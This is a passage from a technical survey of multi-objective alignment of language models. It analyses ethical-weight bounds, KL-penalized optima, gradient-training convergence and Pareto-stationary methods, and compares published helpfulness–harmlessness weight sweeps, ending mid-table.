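The left-hand side is the ethical shortfall. The derivation doesn't use convexity, and π can be any policy. The first inequality also limits the loss of individual value to (1 + w)e + d, because E(π) can't exceed E*.

The following bounds are for the Public Civility Game, where w* is 7, with e = 0.01 and perfect training (d = 0).

| Ethical weight | Largest ethical shortfall | Largest loss of individual value |
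|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 1.01 |

The first row is useless, because even the Unethical policy is only 0.74 less ethical than the Ethical one. A weight of 7.1 is enough for an agent that can express the Ethical policy exactly. Suppose another agent can get no closer to it than a policy with value (0.58, 0.23), and can also express the Regimented policy, with value (1.43, 0.12). At a weight of 7.1, the near-ethical policy scores 2.21 and the Regimented policy scores 2.28, so perfect training selects the Regimented policy. The near-ethical policy scores higher only when the weight is above 0.85/0.11, or about 7.7.

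At a weight of 14, the bound of 0.021 rules out the Regimented policy, whose shortfall is 0.12. Raising the weight much further gains little, because the ethical bound can't fall below e, while the possible loss of individual value keeps growing. At a weight of 100, that loss could exceed the 0.59 that the Ethical policy earns. Such losses can occur because a network trained with a very large ethical weight will give up a lot of individual value for a tiny ethical improvement. Doubling the threshold is a reasonable compromise in this game.

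A larger weight helps with training error only if the error, d, stays the same as the weight grows. If d grows in proportion to the rewards, say d = 0.01(1 + w), it doubles every number in the table except those for the weight.

For a language model, the earlier bound on per-token errors also limits e. An error of 0.0001 per token over 500 tokens gives e of at most 0.05. If the threshold is 1, a weight of 2 limits the shortfall to 0.15, and a weight of 10 limits it to about 0.06. Unlike the duality-gap theorem of Chen and colleagues, this bound requires the network to approximate only one policy, and only on the texts that policy produces.

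### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty in RLHF works against the ethical weight when the reference model itself writes harmful responses. For a single prompt, let r(y) be the weighted reward of response y. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the response and the second sum is the KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref). To find the best distribution, add a multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1 and set the derivative for each response to zero. This makes r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the same for all responses, which gives

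π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *EXACT*, a paper on personalizing a model's output while it generates text, derives this formula and notes that the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so *EXACT* (2026) can call the maximizer unique.

Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this back into the objective, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) does, turns it into

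β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so a network that cannot express π* does best by minimizing its KL divergence from π*, averaged over prompts. If its score falls short of the unrestricted optimum by g, whether from limited capacity or poor training, that average divergence is g/β. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average total variation distance to √(g/(2β)). With g = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the expected value of any reward between 0 and 1 differs from its value under π* by at most about 0.07.

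Some algorithms fit the network differently. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard weighted-sum method that first computes the unrestricted optimum for a weighted sum of estimated action values, with a KL penalty toward the previous policy. Because this optimum may lie outside the policies the network can express, the method then projects it back by minimizing KL(π*‖π), with the two distributions in the opposite order. (Their own algorithm computes a separate optimum for each objective and applies the weights only in the projection.)

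The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters for a network that cannot suppress harm completely. Suppose it can't bring the probability of a harmful response below 5%, while the optimum π* gives that response a probability of 10⁻⁵. With just two responses, KL(π‖π*), which direct training minimizes, is 0.38, and KL(π*‖π), which a projection step minimizes, is 0.05. If a larger ethical weight lowers the optimum's probability to 10⁻⁹, KL(π‖π*) rises to 0.84, while KL(π*‖π) hardly changes. Raising the weight therefore keeps increasing the penalty on harm in direct training but adds almost none in a projection step. If more capacity or a different setting could reduce the 5%, only direct training would gain much from the extra weight.

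### One optimum for each weight

The penalty also changes the frontier. Subtracting βKL from each component of a policy's value vector gives its penalized value vector. When the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum of these components is the training objective.

An even response-level mixture of two policies has rewards equal to the average of theirs, and its KL divergence is at most the average of theirs, because KL is a convex function of the response probabilities. The mixture's penalized value vector is therefore at least as good on every objective as the midpoint between the two policies' vectors, and strictly better if the policies differ on any prompt that occurs. The frontier for an unrestricted policy therefore curves outward everywhere, with no flat stretches, so each set of weights selects a single point.

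Lu and colleagues use the same idea in CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning) to solve the problem of choosing weights on a flat stretch of the frontier. They add αf(π(s)) to every component of the reward, where f is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities and α sets its strength. In practice, f is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, up to a constant. They prove that each set of positive weights then has exactly one optimal value vector, which moves continuously as the weights change. The optimum is unique because, if two different policies were both optimal, averaging their action probabilities in a state where they differ would give a strictly larger bonus without lowering the weighted reward, so neither would be optimal.

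The entropy bonus helps in the paper's two-state example, where no practical choice of weights selected the policy worth (10, 4.5) without it. With the bonus, the odds of action a₀ in state s₀ are exp((4 − 8w)/α), where w is the weight on the first objective. Setting w to 0.5 + 0.042α gives a₀ the required probability of 5/12.

| α | Weight | Resulting value | Value if the weight is 0.01 too high |
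|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | anything from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) | (12.5, 2) |
| 0.1 | 0.504 | (10.00, 4.50) | (11.04, 3.46) |
| 0.5 | 0.521 | (9.96, 4.51) | (10.20, 4.28) |

A stronger bonus makes the result less sensitive to the weight but reduces the reward somewhat. At α = 0.5, the agent chooses the inferior action in s₁ about 1.4% of the time, so its performance falls slightly below the original frontier. When Lu and colleagues trained a network on this example, α = 0.1 removed most of the earlier fluctuation between corners, and α = 0.5 gave an almost perfect estimate of the penalized frontier.

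In tests on four simulated robots, with five runs each and randomly chosen weights, CAPQL did better than two earlier weighted-sum methods, which could use only a few discrete settings for each joint. A version of one of these methods adapted to continuous actions also did worse than CAPQL and varied more between runs, so the discrete settings don't explain the whole difference. On a hopping robot, raising α made learning faster and steadier, but final performance fell at the highest value, 0.8.

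These guarantees cover unrestricted policies. A network may be unable to represent the averaged policy used in the uniqueness proof, so a weak penalty can leave the dent in place. In the memoryless AA/BB model, suppose the reference model writes all four texts with equal probability. At equal weights and β = 0.1, the unrestricted optimum has values (0.497, 0.497). The memoryless model has two best settings, one that writes A with probability 0.993 at each position and one that does the same with B. Their values are about (0.986, 0.00005) and its mirror image, so the optimum jumps from one to the other as the weight passes 0.5. At equal weights, the model has a single best setting only when β is at least 0.25, and that setting is the reference model, with values (0.25, 0.25).

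### Why some harm always remains

The KL penalty prevents an exactly ethical optimum even if the network can express one. Return to the harmful response worth (1, −1) and the safe response worth (0, 0). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either, and let β be 0.1. The harmful response has a weighted reward of 1 − w, so under the closed-form optimum the odds of harm are

exp((1 − w)/β).

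| Ethical weight | Probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 27% |
| 1.5 | 0.67% |
| 2 | 0.0045% |
| 3 | 0.0000002% |

Any weight above 1 would remove the harmful response completely if there were no penalty. The penalty keeps the response's probability above zero, although that probability falls quickly as the weight increases. At a weight of 2, a million conversations with this prompt would contain about 45 harmful responses.

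The designer therefore has to choose an acceptable probability of harm, ε. This requires a weight of 1 + β ln((1 − ε)/ε), which for one in a million is about 2.4 at β = 0.1 and 14.8 at β = 1. If the harmful response is 1,000 times as likely as the safe one under the reference model, the weight at β = 0.1 rises by 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.7. These weights are modest because the harmful response is much worse than the safe one. When two options score almost the same, both remain likely under the penalty. If an agent chose among the three civility policies as whole plans, with equal reference odds and β = 0.1, a weight of 7.1 would give the Ethical plan only a 53% probability and the Regimented plan nearly all the rest. At a weight of 14, the Regimented plan's probability would be about 0.02%.

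The penalty fits into the shortfall bound as an extra term. Let K be the KL divergence of the near-ethical policy from the reference. That policy pays a penalty of βK, and the trained policy's own penalty can't be negative, so the bound becomes

E* − E(π) ≤ ((1 + w)e + d + βK) / (w − w*),

where d is now the training error on the penalized objective. The proof for *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* uses a similar comparison between the penalized scores of the trained policy and a target policy. In the example with two responses, K is ln 2, or 0.69, so at a weight of 2 the bound is 0.07. The true shortfall is 0.000045, so the bound can be very loose. It does show what to watch for, though. K is large when the reference model rarely behaves ethically, and the weight then needs a wider margin.

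The scale of the weights also matters. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive factor leaves the optimum unchanged. Dividing both weights by 1 + w so that they sum to 1 therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by 1 + w. If the weights must sum to 1 and β is fixed at 0.1, the odds of harm cannot fall below exp(−10), about 0.000045, even with all the weight on the ethical objective. CAPQL has the same limit because its weights sum to 1. Lower odds require a smaller β or a larger total weight.

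Whether residual harm remains depends on the concave term. KL and entropy have an infinite slope where a probability is zero, so the first tiny amount of harmful probability always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the weighted reward. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) derives optimal policies for a wider family of penalties with this property, called "barrier" functions. Lu and colleagues also consider the sum of squared probabilities, whose slope stays finite. If the penalty in the two-response example is β(p² + (1 − p)²), the best probability of harm is 1/2 − (w − 1)/(4β) until it reaches zero. At β = 0.1, it is exactly zero for every weight of 1.2 or more. Lu and colleagues chose entropy because an algorithm can estimate it from sampled actions and because it gives the optimal policy a simple exponential form.

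Instead of guessing a weight, a developer can set a safety target and calculate the weight from it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, maximize helpfulness minus the KL penalty, subject to the model's average safety score exceeding the reference model's by a margin b. The multiplier λ on this constraint plays the role of the ethical weight. Inserting the closed-form optimum into the Lagrangian gives an explicit function of λ,

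D(λ) = β E_x ln E_ref[exp((r + λh)/β)],

where r is the helpfulness reward, h is the safety score minus the required level, E_x averages over prompts, and E_ref averages over the reference model's responses. This function is convex, and the λ that minimizes it is the right weight for the target. Finding it requires only scored responses from the reference model. The developer then trains the language model once, on r plus λ times the safety score.

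The theory requires that some policy can do better than the target, and no policy can do better than zero harm. With that target in the two-response example, D(λ) keeps falling as λ grows and has no minimum, so no finite weight achieves zero harm. If the target allows any positive amount of harm, λ is finite.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated λ for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and trained a model for each. The measured safety improvements were close to the predictions. Since the predictions assume an unrestricted policy, limited capacity and imperfect training apparently had little effect on average safety in this range. The experiment provides much less evidence about rare failures. A sample of 128 responses will usually contain no example of a harm that the reference model produces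 once in 100,000 responses, and a model with a good average safety score can still occasionally commit serious violations.

### An apparent dent from unequal KL

The frontier of penalized values has no dents for unrestricted policies, but developers usually plot the rewards without the penalty. That plot can show a dent even when the policy is unrestricted and training is perfect.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and β is 1. With all the weight on the first objective, the optimum gives the first response a probability of e/(e + 2), or 0.576, and each of the others 0.212. Here e is the base of natural logarithms. With equal weights, the first two responses get 0.384 each.

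| Weights | Rewards | KL from reference | Penalized values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.576, 0.212) | 0.123 | (0.453, 0.089) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.384, 0.384) | 0.024 | (0.359, 0.359) |
| (0, 1) | (0.212, 0.576) | 0.123 | (0.089, 0.453) |

The midpoint between the two end models has rewards of (0.394, 0.394), each 0.010 higher than the middle model's, so the middle model appears to lie in a dent. However, its KL divergence from the reference is only a fifth as large as theirs. After the KL penalty, the midpoint of the ends is (0.271, 0.271), far below the middle model's (0.359, 0.359).

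A response-level mixture of the end models would reach the midpoint (0.394, 0.394) with a KL divergence of 0.036. At equal weights its penalized score is 0.358, just below the middle model's 0.359, so the middle model is the correct result of training. The end models move further from the reference model because their objectives give the best response an advantage of 1 over the others, while at equal weights the two good responses have an advantage of only 0.5 over the worthless one. The same β therefore keeps the middle model closer to the reference.

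Allowing every model the same KL divergence removes the dent. Lowering the equal-weight model's β from 1 to about 0.38 raises its KL divergence to 0.123, the same as that of the models at the ends, and raises its rewards to (0.441, 0.441), well above the midpoint. More generally, the value vectors that unrestricted policies can reach under any KL limit form a convex set, because a mixture of two policies within the limit is also within it.

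Lowering β can make the apparent dent deeper or shallower. In this example its depth is 0.010 at β = 1, 0.026 at β = 0.3 and 0.002 at β = 0.1. A developer who trains models at several weights with the same β and finds a shallow dent should therefore compare the models' KL divergences before attributing the dent to the network's capacity.

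## What gradient training reaches

A measured frontier can also have a hole because training stopped at a poor policy when the network could represent a better one. This can happen even if the value set is convex, because the weighted score can still be non-concave in the trained parameters. Suppose a model chooses between two responses worth 1 and 0, and its only parameter is the log-odds u of the better one. The achievable values form an interval, which is convex, but the score is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which is not concave. Gradient ascent still works here because the curve slopes upward everywhere.

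### Guarantees for softmax tables

The same holds for any softmax table, in which every text so far has its own logits. Take one prompt whose best response y* has T tokens, and let V be the model's current score and V* the score of y*. The advantage of a token is the expected score after choosing it minus the expected score before. Raising the logit of the t-th token of y* changes V at a rate equal to that token's advantage times the probability that the model writes the first t tokens of y*. The T advantages add up to V* − V, and each of the probabilities is at least p(y*), the probability of the whole response. The gradient's length is therefore at least

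p(y*) (V* − V) / √T.

A tabular softmax policy gives every response a nonzero probability, so the gradient of the weighted sum can be zero only at the optimum. The weighted sum therefore has no inferior local optimum, whatever the weights.

This doesn't yet prove convergence, because p(y*) could shrink during training. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient ascent on a softmax table converges to the global optimum if the gradients are exact, the step size is small enough, and the process has a positive probability of starting in each state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the remaining gap then shrinks like 1/t after t steps, at a speed that depends on how improbable the best actions become during training.

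Language models don't meet the third condition, since generation starts at a prompt and never in the middle of a response. This matters, for example, when a model first chooses whether to refuse, which has a weighted score of 0.5, or to answer. A careful answer scores 1 and a careless one scores 0. If the model starts by answering half the time and only 10% of its answers are careful, answering is worth 0.1 on average, so training first makes it refuse more often. The model also learns to be careful from the answers it still gives, and once more than half of them are careful, training starts to make answering more likely.

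Let u be the log-odds of answering and g the initial share of careful answers. With exact gradients and very small steps, u + e^u falls by (1/(g(1 − g)) − 4)/2 before the probability of answering starts to rise. For g = 0.1, that probability drops to about 7% and then recovers. For g = 0.01, it drops to about 2 × 10⁻²¹. It would still recover eventually with exact gradients, but a model that learns from sampled responses would in practice never answer again. If some training responses began just after the decision to answer, the model would learn to be careful however rarely it chose to answer.

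### A local optimum in the memoryless model

The proof for tables changes one logit at a time, which a network with shared parameters generally can't do. Take the memoryless two-token model, with probability p that the first token is A and q that the second is. At weight 0.6 on the first objective, AA is worth 0.6 and BB is worth 0.4, and the model's score is

0.6pq + 0.4(1 − p)(1 − q).

The slope with respect to p is 0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4, and the slope with respect to q is p − 0.4. At p = q = 0.3, both slopes are −0.1, so gradient ascent from there lowers both probabilities. The slopes then become more negative, and the model ends at BB. Its score rises from 0.25 to 0.4 without ever falling, but AA would have scored 0.6. Training the logits of p and q, rather than p and q themselves, multiplies each slope by a positive number, so the model still ends at BB.

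At weight w, the slopes are q − (1 − w) and p − (1 − w), so training that starts at p = q = 0.3 reaches AA only if w is above 0.7. AA is the better choice whenever w is above 0.5. Training from this start therefore gives the wrong policy for all weights between 0.5 and 0.7, while training from p = q = 0.5 gives the right one.

If the model's second token can depend on its first, training from the same starting probabilities leads to AA. Suppose the first token is initially A with probability 0.3, and the second is A with probability 0.3 regardless of the first. In a numerical solution of the gradient equations, the probability of starting with A falls to about 0.22, then rises toward 1 as the model learns to follow A with another A. Limited capacity can therefore harm training as well as change the shape of the frontier.

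Some of the guarantee still holds for very wide networks. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* that natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient, converges to a globally optimal policy for sufficiently wide two-layer networks. Their result does not cover a language model of fixed size.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a sufficient condition aimed at language models. They use the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which for a score V with maximum V* requires

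½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V)

for some μ > 0. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a step of size 1/L raises V by at least ‖∇V‖²/(2L), which is at least μ/L of the remaining gap. The gap therefore shrinks by a constant fraction at every step, even if V is not concave. The theorem assumes that scores are at most B, that token probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and that the gradients from the tokens of the best response reinforce each other. It then gives

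μ = (1/2B) [ p(y*)/(1 − p(y*)) · s(y*) γ − 2Bσ ],

where s(y*) is the best response's weighted score, σ is the largest singular value of the logits' derivatives with respect to the parameters, and γ combines the constants from the assumptions.

The condition is useful only if μ is positive, which is hard to achieve for long responses. If a model gives each of the 500 tokens of the best response a probability of 0.99, it writes the whole response with probability 0.0066. Even if that response has the maximum score B, γ must then be more than about 300 times σ. The inequality also covers only one prompt at a time, and gradients from different prompts can cancel when training averages them. Still, the formula gives plausible reasons why the same training works on one model and stalls on another. The first model may already write the best response more often, or its parameters may affect the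 logits more evenly.

### Holes in a weight sweep

When developers train one model per weight to map a frontier, failures at the middle weights can look just like a concave part.

If the memoryless model has a third token, C, and CC is worth (0.8, 0.8), then CC scores 0.8 at every weight. It is the best response whenever the weight on the first objective is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the model can represent it. But if the model starts with probabilities of 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.1 for C at each position, choosing C first scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 on average, because the second token is rarely C. The model's overall average is about 0.21, so training makes C rarer at every weight. The sweep returns AA at weights above 0.5 and BB at weights below 0.5, but never CC. At exactly 0.5, the model gets stuck between A and B with a value of (0.25, 0.25), and even a tiny disturbance moves it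 to AA or BB.

The true frontier bulges outward at CC, but a developer who plotted only these results would see two extreme models with a deep dent between them. At equal weights, training reaches CC if C starts with a probability above 0.24 and A and B start out equally likely.

Comparing weighted scores can tell the two cases apart if someone has found a candidate in the gap. A policy in a truly concave part scores below one of the ends at every weight. At equal weights, CC scores 0.8 and the trained models at the ends score 0.5, so training missed CC. Without such a candidate, the developer can repeat the middle weights from different starting models. If any new run has a higher weighted score than the old run at the same weight, the old run had not reached the optimum. If none does, the question stays open, because all the starting models may share the same weakness.

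### When one objective falls during training

Lu and Jiang study a related failure, which they call cross-objective interference: training on a combined score improves some objectives while others get worse. Their analysis begins with an idealized update that maximizes the expected score s minus a KL penalty of strength 1/η for moving away from the current policy. As in the closed-form optimum under a KL penalty, the update multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηs) and rescales. For a small η, the change in the average reward on objective m is

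η × Cov(r_m, s) + O(η²),

with the covariance taken over the model's own responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The objective improves if the responses that score well overall also tend to do well on that objective.

When the score is a weighted sum, the covariance of objective m with the score is the sum of λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j) over the objectives j. Suppose a hard objective has variance 0.01, an easy one has variance 0.09, and their covariance is −0.02. With weights of 0.5 each, the hard objective's covariance with the score is 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −0.005, so it gets worse. The easy objective's covariance is 0.035. The hard objective improves only if its weight is above 2/3. These covariances change during training, so an objective can rise early and fall later.

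The main experiments use MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They compare nine existing ways of combining objectives, including fixed equal weights and Tchebycheff scalarization, with a new method called COVER. Interference means that one objective falls from its peak by more than a noise threshold and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. This happened in 19 of 30 runs on three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the objective that fell was always accuracy. Eighteen of those runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was the equal-weight run on Qwen3-1.7B.

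Larger models differed as much. During training, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral 8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. The starting model clearly matters, but these models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that μ is the reason.

To check whether training on several objectives caused the fall, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone. The last column is the sum of the three final test scores from these runs.

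| Training objective | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 2.025 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1.089 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 2.320 |

Training on all three objectives with equal weights left accuracy 0.18 lower than training on accuracy alone, and accuracy fell by 0.141 from its peak instead of 0.059. But the equal-weight model has the highest sum, which its training was meant to maximize. Its lower accuracy may be the trade-off that maximizes an equally weighted sum, so this kind of interference is not evidence of a local optimum or a concave frontier. The clarity column is better evidence of a training failure. The model trained only on clarity should have the highest clarity, but the equal-weight model scores 0.044 higher.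 These are averages of three seeds, and the clarity-only runs have a standard deviation of 0.026, so the evidence is modest.

The conciseness reward complicates the comparison because a value set is defined for fixed rewards, and this one changes during training and differs between runs. A response earns it by being shorter than the average of all earlier responses in the same run. As responses get shorter, that average falls, so the model has to keep shortening them to earn the reward. The responses of the model trained with equal weights shrank from 989 tokens to 113, and those of the model trained only on conciseness shrank to 2.

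The sign of the covariance predicted some declines but not others. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the score on 42% of training prompts and fell by 0.04, while constraint following rose by 0.19. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts but still fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law covering only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, since many small steps that each raise accuracy would not lower it overall. More likely, real updates differ from the idealized one, which changes each prompt's responses separately, while a network's shared parameters link them. Even if the policy were a table of whole responses instead of a network, an ordinary gradient step would weight each response by its squared probability, which can reverse the sign. Large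 steps, sampling noise and differences between training and test problems could also contribute.

COVER raises an objective's weight whenever its measured covariance with the update falls below a target. On MATH-500, with a target of 0.40 for accuracy, final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 under equal weights, and the fall from the peak was 0.101 instead of 0.149. Conciseness was lower, at 0.859 instead of 0.959. The covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, up to 74% of the total. This comparison therefore doesn't show whether tracking the covariance helps more than just giving accuracy a larger weight. With a target of 0.15, final accuracy was 0.351, no better than with equal weights. COVER also did not prevent a collapse on XSum, a summarization task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 under equal weights.

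Random seeds alone can produce an apparent dent. Final accuracy in the equal-weight runs had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 over three seeds. Suppose the true scores of three models in a weight sweep lie on a straight segment, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The gap between the middle model and the midpoint of the other two then has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √1.5, or about 0.05. With one run per weight, a dent of 0.05 on one objective could easily come from seed noise.

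### Pareto stationarity and conflicting gradients

Some methods change the direction of each update when the objectives' gradients conflict. Proofs usually show that these methods converge to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change in the parameters improves all objectives at first order. Equivalently, some non-negative weights that add up to 1 make the weighted sum of the gradients zero. Every Pareto-optimal setting of the parameters is Pareto-stationary if the objectives are differentiable and the parameters unconstrained, but many poor settings are Pareto-stationary too.

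Suppose the three-token model writes A, B and C with probabilities 8/21, 8/21 and 5/21 at each position. At equal weights, choosing A or B first is worth 0.5 × 8/21 = 4/21, and choosing C first is worth 0.8 × 5/21 = 4/21. Because all three choices are worth the same, the equal-weight gradient is exactly zero and this policy is Pareto stationary. Its value is about (0.19, 0.19), while CC gives (0.8, 0.8).

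The classical multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the shortest combination is zero, the point is Pareto stationary and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the combination gives a direction that improves every objective. In the two-token model at p = q = 0.3, the gradients of the two objectives are (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.7, −0.7), which cancel at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. MGDA therefore stops where it starts, with value (0.09, 0.49). This point is on the concave frontier, where weighted-sum training would not end up. However, the starting model determined the trade-off, rather than the developer's preferences.

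*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method designed to preserve the influence of the developer's weights. RACO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a separate loss for each objective. It starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction to help the objective that would otherwise do worst. The correction's size is a fraction c of the weighted gradient's length. Because the correction can favor a low-priority objective too strongly, RACO caps each objective's share of it at the developer's weight for that objective.

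They prove that every limit point of the training is Pareto stationary and also a stationary point of the weighted loss. After T steps of size η, the smallest squared gradient of the weighted loss so far is at most

2 × (initial weighted loss) / (η(1 − c²)T).

Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss also leads to stationary points of that loss. RACO may reach a better one, or reach one sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it finds the optimum. At p = q = 0.3 in the two-token model with weight 0.6, the weighted gradient points toward BB and the correction points the opposite way. With c = 0.4, the correction shortens each step by 40%, but training still ends at BB.

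Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, using 92,858 preference pairs. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so quality and conciseness conflicted. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B at five weights between 0.2 and 0.8, and RACO had the outermost frontier on both models. The cap on the correction made the most difference at the extreme weights.

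They compared RACO with two other methods, one of which was plain descent on the weighted loss, on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They used four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and three objective weights. GPT-5.1 judged the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79% and were above 50% in 18 of the 24 settings. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts and ties counted as half a win, which would imply a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. If so, nine of the win rates are clearly above 50% and none is clearly below.

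*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, by He and Maghsudi (2025), introduces PAMA, which is meant to reduce the computation this kind of method needs. MGDA needs a separate gradient over the whole model for every objective, a heavy computation with billions of parameters. PAMA instead replaces negative advantages with zero and chooses the weights from the objectives' advantages. The problem then has an explicit solution, which is to put all the weight on the smallest advantage, and the computation needed to choose the weights grows only with the number of objectives.

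He and Maghsudi state that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the average over responses. The claim can fail if PAMA applies the rule to each response separately. In the two-token model, starting at p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, AA is better than average on the first objective and worse on the second, so the smaller of its two advantages is zero. The same is true of BB with the objectives reversed, and the other two texts are below average on both. PAMA would therefore never update the model, which has value (0.18, 0.28). That point is not Pareto stationary, and p = q = 0.45 is better on both objectives, at (0.20, 0.30). If PAMA averages the advantages first, it does update the model, but a small average advantage doesn't imply a small gradient.

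He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, a larger GPT-2 for humor and length, and LLaMA-2 7B for harmlessness and length. PAMA ended with higher values of both rewards than training on a fixed weighted sum did on the small GPT-2 (over eight trials) and on LLaMA-2. No policy can beat the maximizer of a positively weighted sum on both objectives, so a concave frontier can't explain this result. Either the weighted-sum training fell short of its optimum or PAMA's models moved further from the reference model.

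PAMA did much worse in Lu and Jiang's experiments, where it failed to learn on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. MGDA lost 0.42 of its peak accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gradients of the three objectives had mostly non-negative cosine similarities throughout training, so they rarely conflicted. Accuracy still fell, which suggests that resolving gradient conflicts would not have prevented the drop.

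## What measured helpfulness and harmlessness frontiers show

Several papers attribute gaps in language models' trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness to non-convexity, but few report the scores needed to check this. The scores they do report don't establish that any network's representable value set has a concave part. A measured frontier can also have a concave part because of seed noise, unequal KL divergences or failed training.

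### Claims of a geometric gap

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 workshop study at the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes the most direct claim. Its abstract attributes poor coverage of the frontier to both an optimization gap and a geometric gap, and adds that closing only one was not enough in the setting studied. The proposed remedy combines meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt easily to new tasks, with a "geometry-aware" replacement for the weighted sum. The abstract names no models or datasets and gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large either gap was or how the experiments distinguished the two.

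It is hard to tell whether a frontier has a dent, because replacing the weighted sum can fill in the middle of a frontier even when it has none. On a straight frontier, for example, a weighted-sum sweep returns two clusters at the ends, while a method that aims for balance finds the middle. The same would happen on a frontier with a dent.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy experiment in which weighted-sum training covered a straight frontier unevenly. A simulated fisherman spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time. The expected catch and expected wood therefore add up to 100 whatever the agent does, which makes the frontier straight. Weighted-sum training at nine weights often produced mostly one resource, while the paper's own method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), spread its results along the line.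 The paper also cites the textbook point that weighted sums can miss non-convex regions, but this frontier has none.

A second ICLR abstract, *One Model, Many Goals*, describes the same two failures: models lose sensitivity to the stated preference because gradients interfere, and weighted sums miss non-convex regions. It reports denser coverage of the frontier and "better access to extreme goal modes" with a method that addresses both. A weighted sum can select the ends of a frontier whatever its shape. If the extreme modes are the policies that put nearly all the priority on one goal, better access to them must therefore come from fixing a training problem, not from reaching non-convex regions.

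### Three weight sweeps

A sweep can provide better evidence because it shows where the intermediate models lie relative to the line segment between the two endpoints. Three published sweeps cover helpfulness and harmlessness.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained a single model that takes the desired weights in its prompt. At each training step, the model generates two responses, and reward models score both. The algorithm, MO-ODPO, then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the response with the higher weighted score more likely. It doesn't use the size of the score difference, so under a KL penalty its optimum differs somewhat from that of a weighted sum.

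He and colleagues compared MOC, which also uses one model for all weights, with five models they trained separately on fixed weighted sums. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), with several others. PLC temporarily reduces the penalty for harming one objective if the others gain enough.

| Sweep | Language model | Reward models | Weights | Error bars | Middle points |
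|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS and XXS | PaLM 2 XS | 11 | None | Plotted without values |
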